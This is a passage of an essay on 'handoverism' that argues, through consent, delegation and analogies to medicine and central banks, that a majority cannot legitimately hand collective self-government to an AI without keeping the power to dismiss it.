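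Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he opposes letting AI govern society, which he distinguished from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found this consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writing reasonably suggests that he supports a handover.

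Amodei's distinction concerns what the AI does, but it also matters whose decision it is. The woman with breast cancer can release her surgeon from duties he owes her, but she cannot release the government from duties it owes her neighbours. If a country let an AI set taxes or run its courts, the AI's decisions would bind people who had never agreed to this. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would ask a godlike AI to "arrange the world as you see fit" once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning it reliably shared their aims. She asks where the consent of most of humanity would come in. Even if a billion people sincerely wanted the AI to do this, they could not waive everyone else's rights.

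Societies delegate collective decisions without unanimous consent. Voters elect a parliament, which may let a central bank set interest rates, but voters can replace the parliament and the parliament can change the bank's powers. A majority might legitimately let an AI make some public decisions on similar terms. But if no later majority could dismiss the AI, the arrangement would be like Mill's slavery contract, except that many of the people bound by it would never have agreed to it.

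A woman who uses a self-driving car is delegating her own decision. A law against human driving would take that decision from everyone, though a government might justify it by the lives it saved among other road users. A government has no comparable reason to make her accept an AI's choice between two breast operations, because the risks are mainly hers.

Some of the apparent support for a collective handover may also be resignation. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, told a Harvard audience that the AI industry had reached a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people agree because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. They resemble a patient who has not waived anything, but says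 "whatever you think best" because she assumes doctors always decide. Mowshowitz argues that nobody has a stable alternative apart from not building superintelligent AI. If he is right, people have fewer options than they would like, but that does not mean they have consented.

Private delegation can have collective effects when people vote. A voter who asks an AI system whom to support gives up only her own judgement, and people have long followed the advice of parties, unions and relatives. But her vote helps decide how other people live, and Susienka counts citizens among those who have duties to one another. If millions of voters follow the same system, the company that runs it could gain power over the whole country, even though each voter was free to ignore its advice.
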